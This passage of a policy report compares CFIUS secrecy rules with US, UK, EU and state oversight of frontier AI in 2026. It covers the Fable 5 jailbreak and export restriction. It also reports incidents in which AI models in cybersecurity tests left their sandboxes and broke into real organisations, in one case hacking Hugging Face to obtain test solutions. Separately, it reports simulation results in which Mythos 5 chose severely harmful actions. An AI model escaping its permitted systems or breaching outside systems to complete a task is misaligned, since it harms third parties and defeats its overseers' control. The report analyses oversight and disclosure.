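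If Congress gave CFIUS a law like the one on tax rulings, and an official had to publish the clearance of Brennvik's purchase, replacing the names with labels would not be enough to hide the companies' identities. Anyone who searched for foreign purchases of sensor makers in Kansas would find the deal within minutes. The official would have to consider each fact in the file separately.

| Fact in the file | How it could give the deal away | What the ruling could say |
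|---|---|---|
| The buyer is Norwegian | Probably only a handful of Norwegian buyers file each year | A European manufacturer |
| The company is in Kansas | A news search would find it | Nothing |
| It makes vibration sensors that detect failing engine bearings | Few companies make them | It makes a component for maintaining military equipment |
| The Air Force has no other supplier | Contract records may show this, and an enemy could exploit it | The military could not quickly replace the supplier |
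| The buyer runs a plant with a Chinese state-owned company | Competitors know about the plant, but many European manufacturers have such partners | The same, without the plant's location or product |
| The supply guarantee lasts ten years | Brennvik might mention it in its accounts | More than five years |
| The companies withdrew and refiled, and cleared on a certain date | Brennvik announced its clearance | Nothing |
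| The intelligence agencies assessed the Chinese partner | The assessment is classified | Nothing |

The published ruling might then read as follows:

> Buyer, a European manufacturer, acquired Company, which makes a component for maintaining military equipment. The military could not quickly replace Company as a supplier. Buyer operates a plant with Partner, which the Chinese government owns. CFIUS was concerned that deliveries might stop in a crisis and that Partner might obtain designs or maintenance data through Buyer. It cleared the purchase after Buyer agreed to guarantee supply for more than five years, keep maintenance data in the United States, restrict access to designs, give notice of foreign visitors and pay for an outside auditor. CFIUS did not require Buyer to leave its partnership.

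The last sentence would be especially valuable to Marchetti, which also has a Chinese state-owned partner, because it shows that such a partnership does not automatically rule out buying a military supplier. Marchetti still would not know whether officials trusted Brennvik's partner more than they would trust its own, because that judgment is in the classified assessment.

Whether the ruling protects Brennvik depends on how many other deals fit the description. CFIUS received 79 notices for manufacturers in 2025. Suppose a quarter had European buyers, a quarter of the American companies supplied the military, a third of the buyers had Chinese state partners, and these traits were unrelated. About 20 notices would have the first trait, about five the first two, and fewer than two all three. No outsider has a list of the 79, but a determined reader could assemble much of one from company announcements.

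CFIUS could make individual cases harder to identify by waiting. If it pooled three years of rulings and left out their dates, the pool would cover about 240 notices at the 2025 rate, and about five would fit the description. Pooling five years would raise that to about eight. These numbers are somewhat too high, because companies file some deals more than once. Leaving out the Chinese partner would triple the number of matches, but Marchetti would then lose the fact it most needs.

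Marchetti would recognize the ruling immediately even in a much larger pool, because it bid for Cedar Fork, knows about Brennvik's plant in China and saw the announcement that CFIUS had cleared the sale. The tax regulation's test depends on what people in the industry could work out, so CFIUS would have to delete more. Waiting would still help, because after five years the Air Force might have found a second supplier, and the terms Brennvik accepted would matter less to its competitors.

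If too few deals fit, CFIUS could report on them together. It might say that over five years it had cleared a certain number of purchases of military suppliers by companies with Chinese state partners, and that most of the buyers had to guarantee supply. Marchetti would learn which conditions were normal but not how they fit together in one case. CFIUS could also ask Brennvik and Cedar Fork to approve a published text when they sign the mitigation agreement, since Section 721(c) allows disclosure to third parties with the parties' consent. Frequent investors might agree readily if they expected to read other companies' rulings in return.

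### Publication methods and what they need

A review body can combine delay with any of the other methods. The numbers of cases in the last column are rough judgments, because the right number depends on how much a reader already knows.

| Method | Where it exists | What it needs | Similar cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named notice of each intervention | UK final orders | Filing is mostly mandatory, or few filers ever face an order | None, because nobody is hidden |
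| Named decisions and reviews without trade secrets | FDA approval packages and rejection letters | Applicants cannot avoid the agency, and the reasons do not depend on intelligence | None |
| Redacted ruling | IRS private letter rulings | A law that allows it, and a way to contest the deletions | About ten or more that fit the published description, not just the same industry |
| Redacted legal opinion | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Legal reasoning that makes sense without the secret facts, and a deadline for the officials who edit it | Few, unless the opinion also has to hide a company |
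| General answer or invented example | Outbound investment program, CFIUS regulations | A point that officials can explain without the original facts | One or two, if officials change the facts enough |
| Statistics on outcomes | UK annual report | Categories broad enough to be safe but narrow enough to be useful | About five or more in each category, unless the cases are already public |
| Delayed publication | IRS rulings on unfinished transactions | Information that becomes less sensitive with time | The number grows only if the agency pools several years and omits the dates |

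## How open is government review of frontier AI today?

No federal law like section 721(c) governs what American officials may publish about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The government has reviewed these models under voluntary agreements since 2024 and under an executive order since June 2026. Officials therefore mostly decide for themselves what to disclose, and they disclosed less in 2026 than before.

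### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things.

One is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials also use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models cross it. The order allows officials to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to tell the public.

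The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with the trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it, though news reports often describe this as a review in the 30 days before release.

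A single clause in the order covers company information. It makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and leaves the definition of that word to the framework. Only Congress, not the President, can create a new FOIA exemption, so officials would have to rely on the existing exemptions for classified material and confidential business information. Those would cover most of what a developer hands over, but they would not stop officials from publishing an unclassified summary of their own conclusions.

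### The unpublished framework

The White House framework for testing AI models was ready by early August, and staff went through it with invited companies on August 4. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The White House had still not released the framework by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

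Public knowledge of the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, based on their accounts, that the framework covers only closed models, which developers don't release for others to download and run. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

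The AI review framework is more secretive than CFIUS. Marchetti can read the CFIUS statute, regulations and risk matrix, but not the decisions. An AI company that the White House did not invite can't even read the rules, including the ones that would protect its own secrets if it took part. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups on the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

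The harm to smaller companies may be modest for now, since the framework excludes open models and will probably not reach developers of weaker models. But those companies have only leaks to rely on for this information. The government has a reason to classify the benchmarks, because attackers might learn from them what to try, or developers how to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or to the confidentiality terms.

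### What CAISI publishes

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing models before the order, and its agreements with developers are also voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Commerce names the companies that submit to testing, whereas CFIUS won't confirm that anyone has filed. But Commerce does not appear to have published the agreements themselves, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may block the release of a bad result.

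The center used to publish results as well. In late 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American testers wrote that they could get around the Claude model's built-in safeguards in most cases. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

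The center has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Members of Congress began asking why in August. The same article, published in November, reported that the office had recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report still calls it CAISI. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

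Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute unwelcome findings, while others think closer ties could bring the center more money and influence. No one has shown that anybody suppressed a report. A small office that keeps losing its directors might stop publishing because it can't keep up. But outsiders can't tell whether the cause is a staff shortage or a decision to stay silent. CAISI has no duty to explain, whereas CFIUS must at least publish yearly statistics.

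### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee of the board review the audits.

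Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four commitments in the accord, none of which includes publishing anything. Audit reports go to the company's board, whereas CFIUS follows up on what auditors find under its mitigation agreements. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

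Officials and the companies met again on December 3 to set deadlines, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company should hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and its board committee should aim to meet by January 31, 2027. The companies also agreed to announce by the end of December how they would set up internal controls. The public may therefore learn something about procedures, but it has not been promised access to the auditors' findings.

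### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence of how the government acts on a frontier model comes from a case outside the voluntary system. Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, a week after the order. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of partners for defensive use. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous-looking requests.

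*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of Amazon's report.

On Friday, June 12, officials telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". They offered no further details, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's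 foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access that evening.

Anthropic protested the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic had an interest in making the order look arbitrary, but reporters who read the letter confirmed Anthropic's main point. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, reports that Lutnick cited export control laws and threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

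Commerce has long used private "is-informed" letters like this one, mostly to stop particular exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It does not publish them, so lawyers had to guess at this letter's legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identified the right statute, the Export Control Reform Act, but discussed its use against weapons of mass destruction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two other powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

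Mayer Brown could also show how far Commerce had departed from its earlier practice, because the department publishes some of its advisory opinions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that giving customers remote access to software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. The June letter treated remote access to a model as requiring a license. Observers of CFIUS could not have documented such a reversal, because the committee does not publish its decisions.

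Commerce probably had the power to publish its reasons. The Export Control Reform Act protects license applications and related information from disclosure, but, unlike section 721(c), it lets the Secretary release them if he finds that doing so is in the national interest.

### The government's account

The administration gave its side in posts and interviews. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI chief, wrote on X the next day that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had reported the jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials had acted "reluctantly". Sacks rejected the claim that the flaw was minor, arguing that only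 the safeguards kept the public from what Anthropic itself had called a dangerous cyber capability. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that other officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of talks. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Officials did not agree on what would end the restriction. Sacks wanted a patch and expected the government to lift the restriction after that. But an administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could work on a patch, but it had no control over the government's defenses.

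The government may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the model. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak. That suspicion would explain why Commerce chose a tool aimed at foreigners, since an ordinary jailbreak would be just as dangerous to Americans in the hands of American criminals. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company's conduct had damaged trust. Because the government never published a reasoned decision, outsiders cannot tell which of these concerns led to the letter.

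### How the restriction ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick let a set of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

Lutnick announced the withdrawal on X and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts routine programming work more often. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had also promised to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic separately announced that it would give the government earlier access to new models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*,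 it was still unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The danger is also still in dispute. Anthropic says that several older and weaker models, some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If so, the restriction protected nobody, because an attacker could have used another model. An independent tester could check this claim, and CAISI did test Fable 5's old and new safeguards. But CAISI's conclusion reached the public through Anthropic, which wrote that the center's researchers agree that the safeguards "are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic may well have reported this accurately, but it would have had no reason to volunteer a less flattering judgment.

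Outside pressure produced little further explanation. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows that Congress was questioning Lutnick within a week. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Such suits are hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's actions from the usual rules for court review of agencies. The end of the controls also removed much of the reason to pursue this one.

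### Has review become compulsory?

Many commentators concluded that voluntary review had become compulsory in practice. The Next Web argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together amount to a gate that companies can't challenge. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form".

The official text supports the word "voluntary", since Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The September accord is also voluntary. No published federal rule requires developers to submit a model before release.

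Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 of the order leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce letter was therefore compatible with the order's wording, although it imposed a license requirement ten days after the order. When Lutnick ended the controls, he wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", words an official might use to describe a preclearance system. According to Mayer Brown, another developer had already given the government a preview of its new models by June 26 and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group whose participation it had shared with officials. The developer called this a short-term step.

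A developer may legally decline to take part, but it has seen officials shut down a competitor's product in an afternoon. That gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, but the order contains no guarantee that officials will leave a model alone after they have seen it. Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

### Named evaluations in Britain

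The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, also depends on voluntary access and can't block a release. It now publishes more than CAISI. At first it didn't name the models it tested. Its May 2024 results reported that five models, identified only by color, all remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. By the end of that year it was naming models in its published results, including the joint reports with the Americans on Claude and o1, and it has continued to do so since CAISI stopped.

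In a February 2024 policy paper, the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive material. Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to the institute's department. Unlike CFIUS, officials there must weigh the public interest in releasing a document before they withhold it to protect a company's commercial interests.

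The published reports present findings about capabilities and safeguards. They contain no reasoned decisions, because the institute doesn't decide whether a model may be released. A developer can learn from them which abilities the testers measured and how its competitors scored, but not what score would lead a government to act.

### The EU's confidentiality article

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators compulsory powers, so it also restricts how they handle companies' information. Article 78 requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the law to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, source code, public and national security, and the effectiveness of inspections and audits, among other interests. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess a risk.

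Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to avoid harming listed interests, but it doesn't flatly ban publication as section 721(c) does. Officials may therefore publish an account of a case if it harms none of those interests, though they don't have to. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models it believes pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Companies must also publish a summary of the content they used to train their models.

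Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the voluntary code of practice that most large developers have signed, they also send it detailed safety reports on each model. They need to publish a summary of those reports only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which gives a company considerable room to decide that it isn't.

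### Yearly summaries in California and New York

In the United States, states have gone furthest in requiring disclosure by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish their safety frameworks. Their transparency reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to matter well beyond the state.

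California's SB 53 combines public reports with confidential ones. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally before any release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The public does not see the risk summaries, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

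To make up for that, the office must publish information similar to the statistics in CFIUS's annual report. Starting January 1, 2027, it must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's attorney general must produce a similar report on disclosures by AI companies' employees. No such report is due yet, so nobody knows whether the office will publish only counts or describe what went wrong.

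New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law, she promised annual reports from that office but did not say whether they would name companies.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
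| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by the office |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office | No regular summary of incidents |

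SB 53 also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. CFIUS does not have to give a similar explanation of what it withholds. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so neither has clearances to explain.

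### What developers publish themselves

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from its system card, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. System cards can run to hundreds of pages. They typically describe how often the model's safeguards failed, any deceptive or unwanted behavior testers saw, and tests of whether the model could help somebody build a weapon or attack a computer network. Developers often include results from outside testers, such as the British institute.

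Companies began publishing system cards voluntarily, and sometimes released models without them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter document of the same kind, weeks later. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. California's SB 53 has made the practice partly compulsory by requiring a transparency report, which can be a system card that contains the required information. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

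The developer still chooses most of the tests and writes up the results. It can describe a weak safeguard in reassuring terms without saying anything false, and readers usually can't repeat the tests because the developer ran some of them on versions it never released. But others can hold a company to its public claims. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that no safeguard is perfect and predicted that testers would find narrow jailbreaks, so anyone could compare Amazon's finding with those statements. Nobody could check the reasons for the June 12 letter in the same way, because the government had published no standard of its own.

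## What would a frontier AI overseer gain or lose by copying this secrecy?

If Congress created a frontier AI overseer and copied section 721(c) into its founding law, officials could not publish what a developer submitted or, as CFIUS reads the rule, anything about the review itself, though developers could still speak publicly about their own reviews.

CFIUS reviews deals, and much of the risk depends on who the buyer is. An AI overseer would review products that millions of people may start using within days, and a weakness in one model can turn up in others. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of foreign investors. No AI overseer has worked under CFIUS-style secrecy, so anyone judging its effects has to reason from CFIUS and from what happened with AI models in 2026.

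### Do developers need secrecy to be candid?

A developer will probably tell officials more about its model's weaknesses if it doesn't expect to read about them in the press. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) makes a version of this argument for voluntary testing. Ball and Frazier write that officials would have to handle information about models as carefully as they handle reports from researchers who find software flaws, or developers would conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

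The comparison with software flaws supports limited secrecy. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. OpenAI did something similar after its models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the flaw existed and that it had told the vendor, and it named the product a week later. Section 721(c) keeps even harmless facts confidential and has no end date, so it protects far more than this practice does.

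Ball and Frazier also expect developers to volunteer for federal testing partly because they fear a headline saying they bypassed it. That fear depends on the public being able to find out who took part. If the overseer neither confirmed nor denied reviews, a developer could skip one and keep quiet about it.

Some evidence comes from the outside investigations that followed the July escape, in which two leading developers opened private files to people who would publish conclusions. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, and announced that the two would publish the terms of their engagement and their findings. METR's report came out in late August. Anthropic later gave METR access to its records of similar incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it.

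However, both companies were already under public scrutiny, and METR had no power to block a model. A developer might tell much less to an overseer that could block its models. In that case it would mainly fear the decision itself, and keeping the decision secret would not ease that fear. In June 2026, officials received Amazon's jailbreak report privately and still forced two Anthropic models offline.

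### Weights, weaknesses and classified threats

Developers most want to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anybody who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nobody proposes that an overseer publish weights, so the danger is theft, which calls for secure computers and tight limits on staff access. FOIA already protects trade secrets such as training methods. Copying section 721(c) would make that protection more certain, but the gain would be modest.

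The case for secrecy is much stronger for weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed. If an overseer published a working jailbreak, thousands of people could try it within hours. Jailbreaks also sometimes work on several companies' models, so publishing one after the first developer has fixed it could still endanger the others. An overseer should therefore warn other developers before it tells the public. A rule copied from section 721(c) would hinder fixes by requiring the first developer's consent for those warnings.

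Secrecy could also leave officials freer to share classified information about threats. Semafor's *View*, a column on the unpublished White House framework, points out that there are no secret tests for car safety, but argues that early access to models may give the government an advantage in cyberattack and defense, which it would want to keep private anyway.

CFIUS is a poor model for sharing intelligence with companies, because Brennvik never saw the intelligence agencies' assessment of its Chinese partner. To warn a developer that foreign hackers were targeting its model, an overseer would need people at the company with security clearances, but not a ban on publishing anything else.

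The government's advantage may also come at users' expense. If a model found a new way into widely used software, an intelligence agency might want to exploit the flaw, while users would want it fixed. There is no evidence that this has happened with a model under review, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if the overseer's findings were secret.

### The AI break-ins of 2026

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from four developers broke into the systems of outside organizations. The disclosures that followed are the best available evidence of what publication achieves.

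On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. During a test called ExploitGym, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and had broken in to get them.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI staff did not realize that their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face published its notice. OpenAI's announcement instead credits the company's security team with discovering the unusual activity internally. Both accounts could be partly right if staff had noticed something odd without knowing where it led. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI learned from a victim's public notice what its own models had done. If Hugging Face had instead reported confidentially to an overseer, OpenAI would not have learned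 this from the report unless officials had guessed which developer to ask.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began on July 23, found three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the next day, and published them on July 30. In the most serious one, a model entered a real company's database because the company shared its name with the fictional target. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Without OpenAI's announcement, these break-ins might have stayed unknown to everyone involved for much longer.

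The other two cases are weaker evidence of a chain reaction:

| Developer | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face announced the attack, then OpenAI identified its models |
| Anthropic | July 30, and a fourth case in September | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | Early August | The news site The Information reported it and Meta confirmed it |
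| Google | Months after the break-ins in May | Google confirmed it |

Fortune (2026) gives the order of events for Meta. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the company's statement "very brief" and vague. Meta may have checked its tests because of the earlier disclosures, or its contractor may have alerted it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a report that Google's models broke into three companies and stopped each time after identifying the target as real.

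### What the disclosures taught

After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Once more companies had disclosed incidents, a pattern appeared that no developer could have seen from its own records. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced the incidents at both Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors that gave the models internet access. The same contractor, Irregular, was involved in both and had also run Google's tests.

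An overseer that received confidential reports from all the developers would have been well placed to notice. But under a rule copied from section 721(c), it could not have told Meta about Anthropic's problem without Anthropic's consent. Officials could have asked every developer to check its contractors and left their lawyers to guess why, much as companies now infer CFIUS's concerns from its questions.

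The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is only half right in concluding that the problem lay in the supply chain for tests, not in independent failures of the models. In July, Anthropic had described its cases as closer to operational failures, since the prompts told the models that they had no internet access. In September it revised that explanation, reporting that the models had also reasoned badly. When researchers reran parts of one test with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could check its analysis.

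Anthropic found its fourth case, from January 2026, while assembling files for METR, after its first search had missed it. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the record before METR had reported anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Developers could also use one another's failures in their tests. Anthropic built exercises that recreated its own incidents and parts of the attack on Hugging Face. In one, a model could complete its task only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real internet. But other companies' disclosures gave it scenarios that its earlier tests lacked.

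Section 721(c) would not have prevented most of this, because it would not have bound Hugging Face or the developers. It would have done more harm in a case like Meta's, where the company disclosed little and the rule would have barred officials who knew more from adding to it. Voluntary disclosure was uneven even without such a rule. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have been insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reporting.

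On October 16, CAISI and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advised companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They also defined near-misses as events that stopped short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Like CFIUS's risk matrix, the guidance turns experience into general advice. It appeared three months after Hugging Face's notice, when companies' own reports had already made its main lesson public.

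### Thresholds, consistency and users

A developer also needs to know in advance which models the overseer will review. In mid-October, developers still could not learn this from the White House framework because it was unpublished. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments, which could matter to Britain's AI Security Institute.

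An overseer could follow CFIUS in publishing its rules on jurisdiction while keeping its decisions secret. But a definition such as "state-of-the-art capabilities" would leave developers unsure about borderline cases, as the word "control" does for foreign investors. Few advisers could help them, because with about five frontier developers, hardly anyone outside the government would see several reviews. A smaller company would struggle to hire an experienced adviser at any price.

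Outsiders would also struggle to check whether officials treated developers alike. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) contrasts the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June with a two-week limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The models may have posed different risks. But the Pentagon had also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and a senior official had called its chief executive "a liar". Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the different treatment reflected the models' risks or the government's conflict with Anthropic.

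Compared with CFIUS, secrecy about frontier AI would hurt users the most. Few people outside Cedar Fork and the Air Force have to act on what the committee learned about a sensor maker. A hospital that connects an AI agent to its network may want to change its security if testers saw the agent leave its permitted systems. The developer's system card might mention the incident, but the hospital would have no independent account to compare with it. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks discovered in June that a government decision could cut off an important supplier without warning.

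### Identifying an anonymous model

CFIUS can hide a deal among 347 filings a year, but CAISI conducts far fewer evaluations. By July 2026 it had conducted more than 40 and had agreements with five developers, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). That is roughly 20 evaluations a year, and some may have covered the same model twice.

Suppose an overseer reviews 24 models in a year, all from five invented developers, and publishes a yearly table without names. Six of the entries fall in the second quarter:

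| Entry | Quarter | Kind of model | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | General | Nothing serious | Cleared |
| 8 | 2 | General | A jailbreak produced working exploits | Cleared after a fix |
| 9 | 2 | Coding agent | Left its test environment | Selected customers first |
| 10 | 2 | Coding agent | Nothing serious | Cleared |
| 11 | 2 | Small, cheap model | Nothing serious | Cleared |
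| 12 | 2 | General | Nothing serious | Cleared |

Quillon, one of the developers, wants to know whose agent escaped. It submitted entries 7 and 10, so it can rule them out. Only one other company, Larkspur, released a coding agent that spring. Larkspur offered it to selected customers for a month before selling it to everyone, which matches the outcome in entry 9. Quillon's sales staff could warn banks about Larkspur's agent by the end of the day.

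Deleting the column on the kind of model would not help, because the limited release would still point to Larkspur. If the overseer also deleted the outcome, Quillon would have four candidates for the quarter. If the overseer deleted the date as well, and Quillon had submitted six of the year's 24 models, Quillon could rule out its own six and would have 18 candidates. But other developers would then learn only that some model had once left its test environment.

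An AI overseer would find it harder than CFIUS to hide a company in aggregate statistics because it would have far fewer cases. Dividing 347 CFIUS filings evenly among four quarters and three kinds of business would put about 29 in each group. The same division of 24 models would leave two in each, and a company that owned one would have only the other left to identify. CFIUS could hide Brennvik by pooling five years of cases, but an AI overseer that waited that long would publish findings about models that hardly anyone still used.

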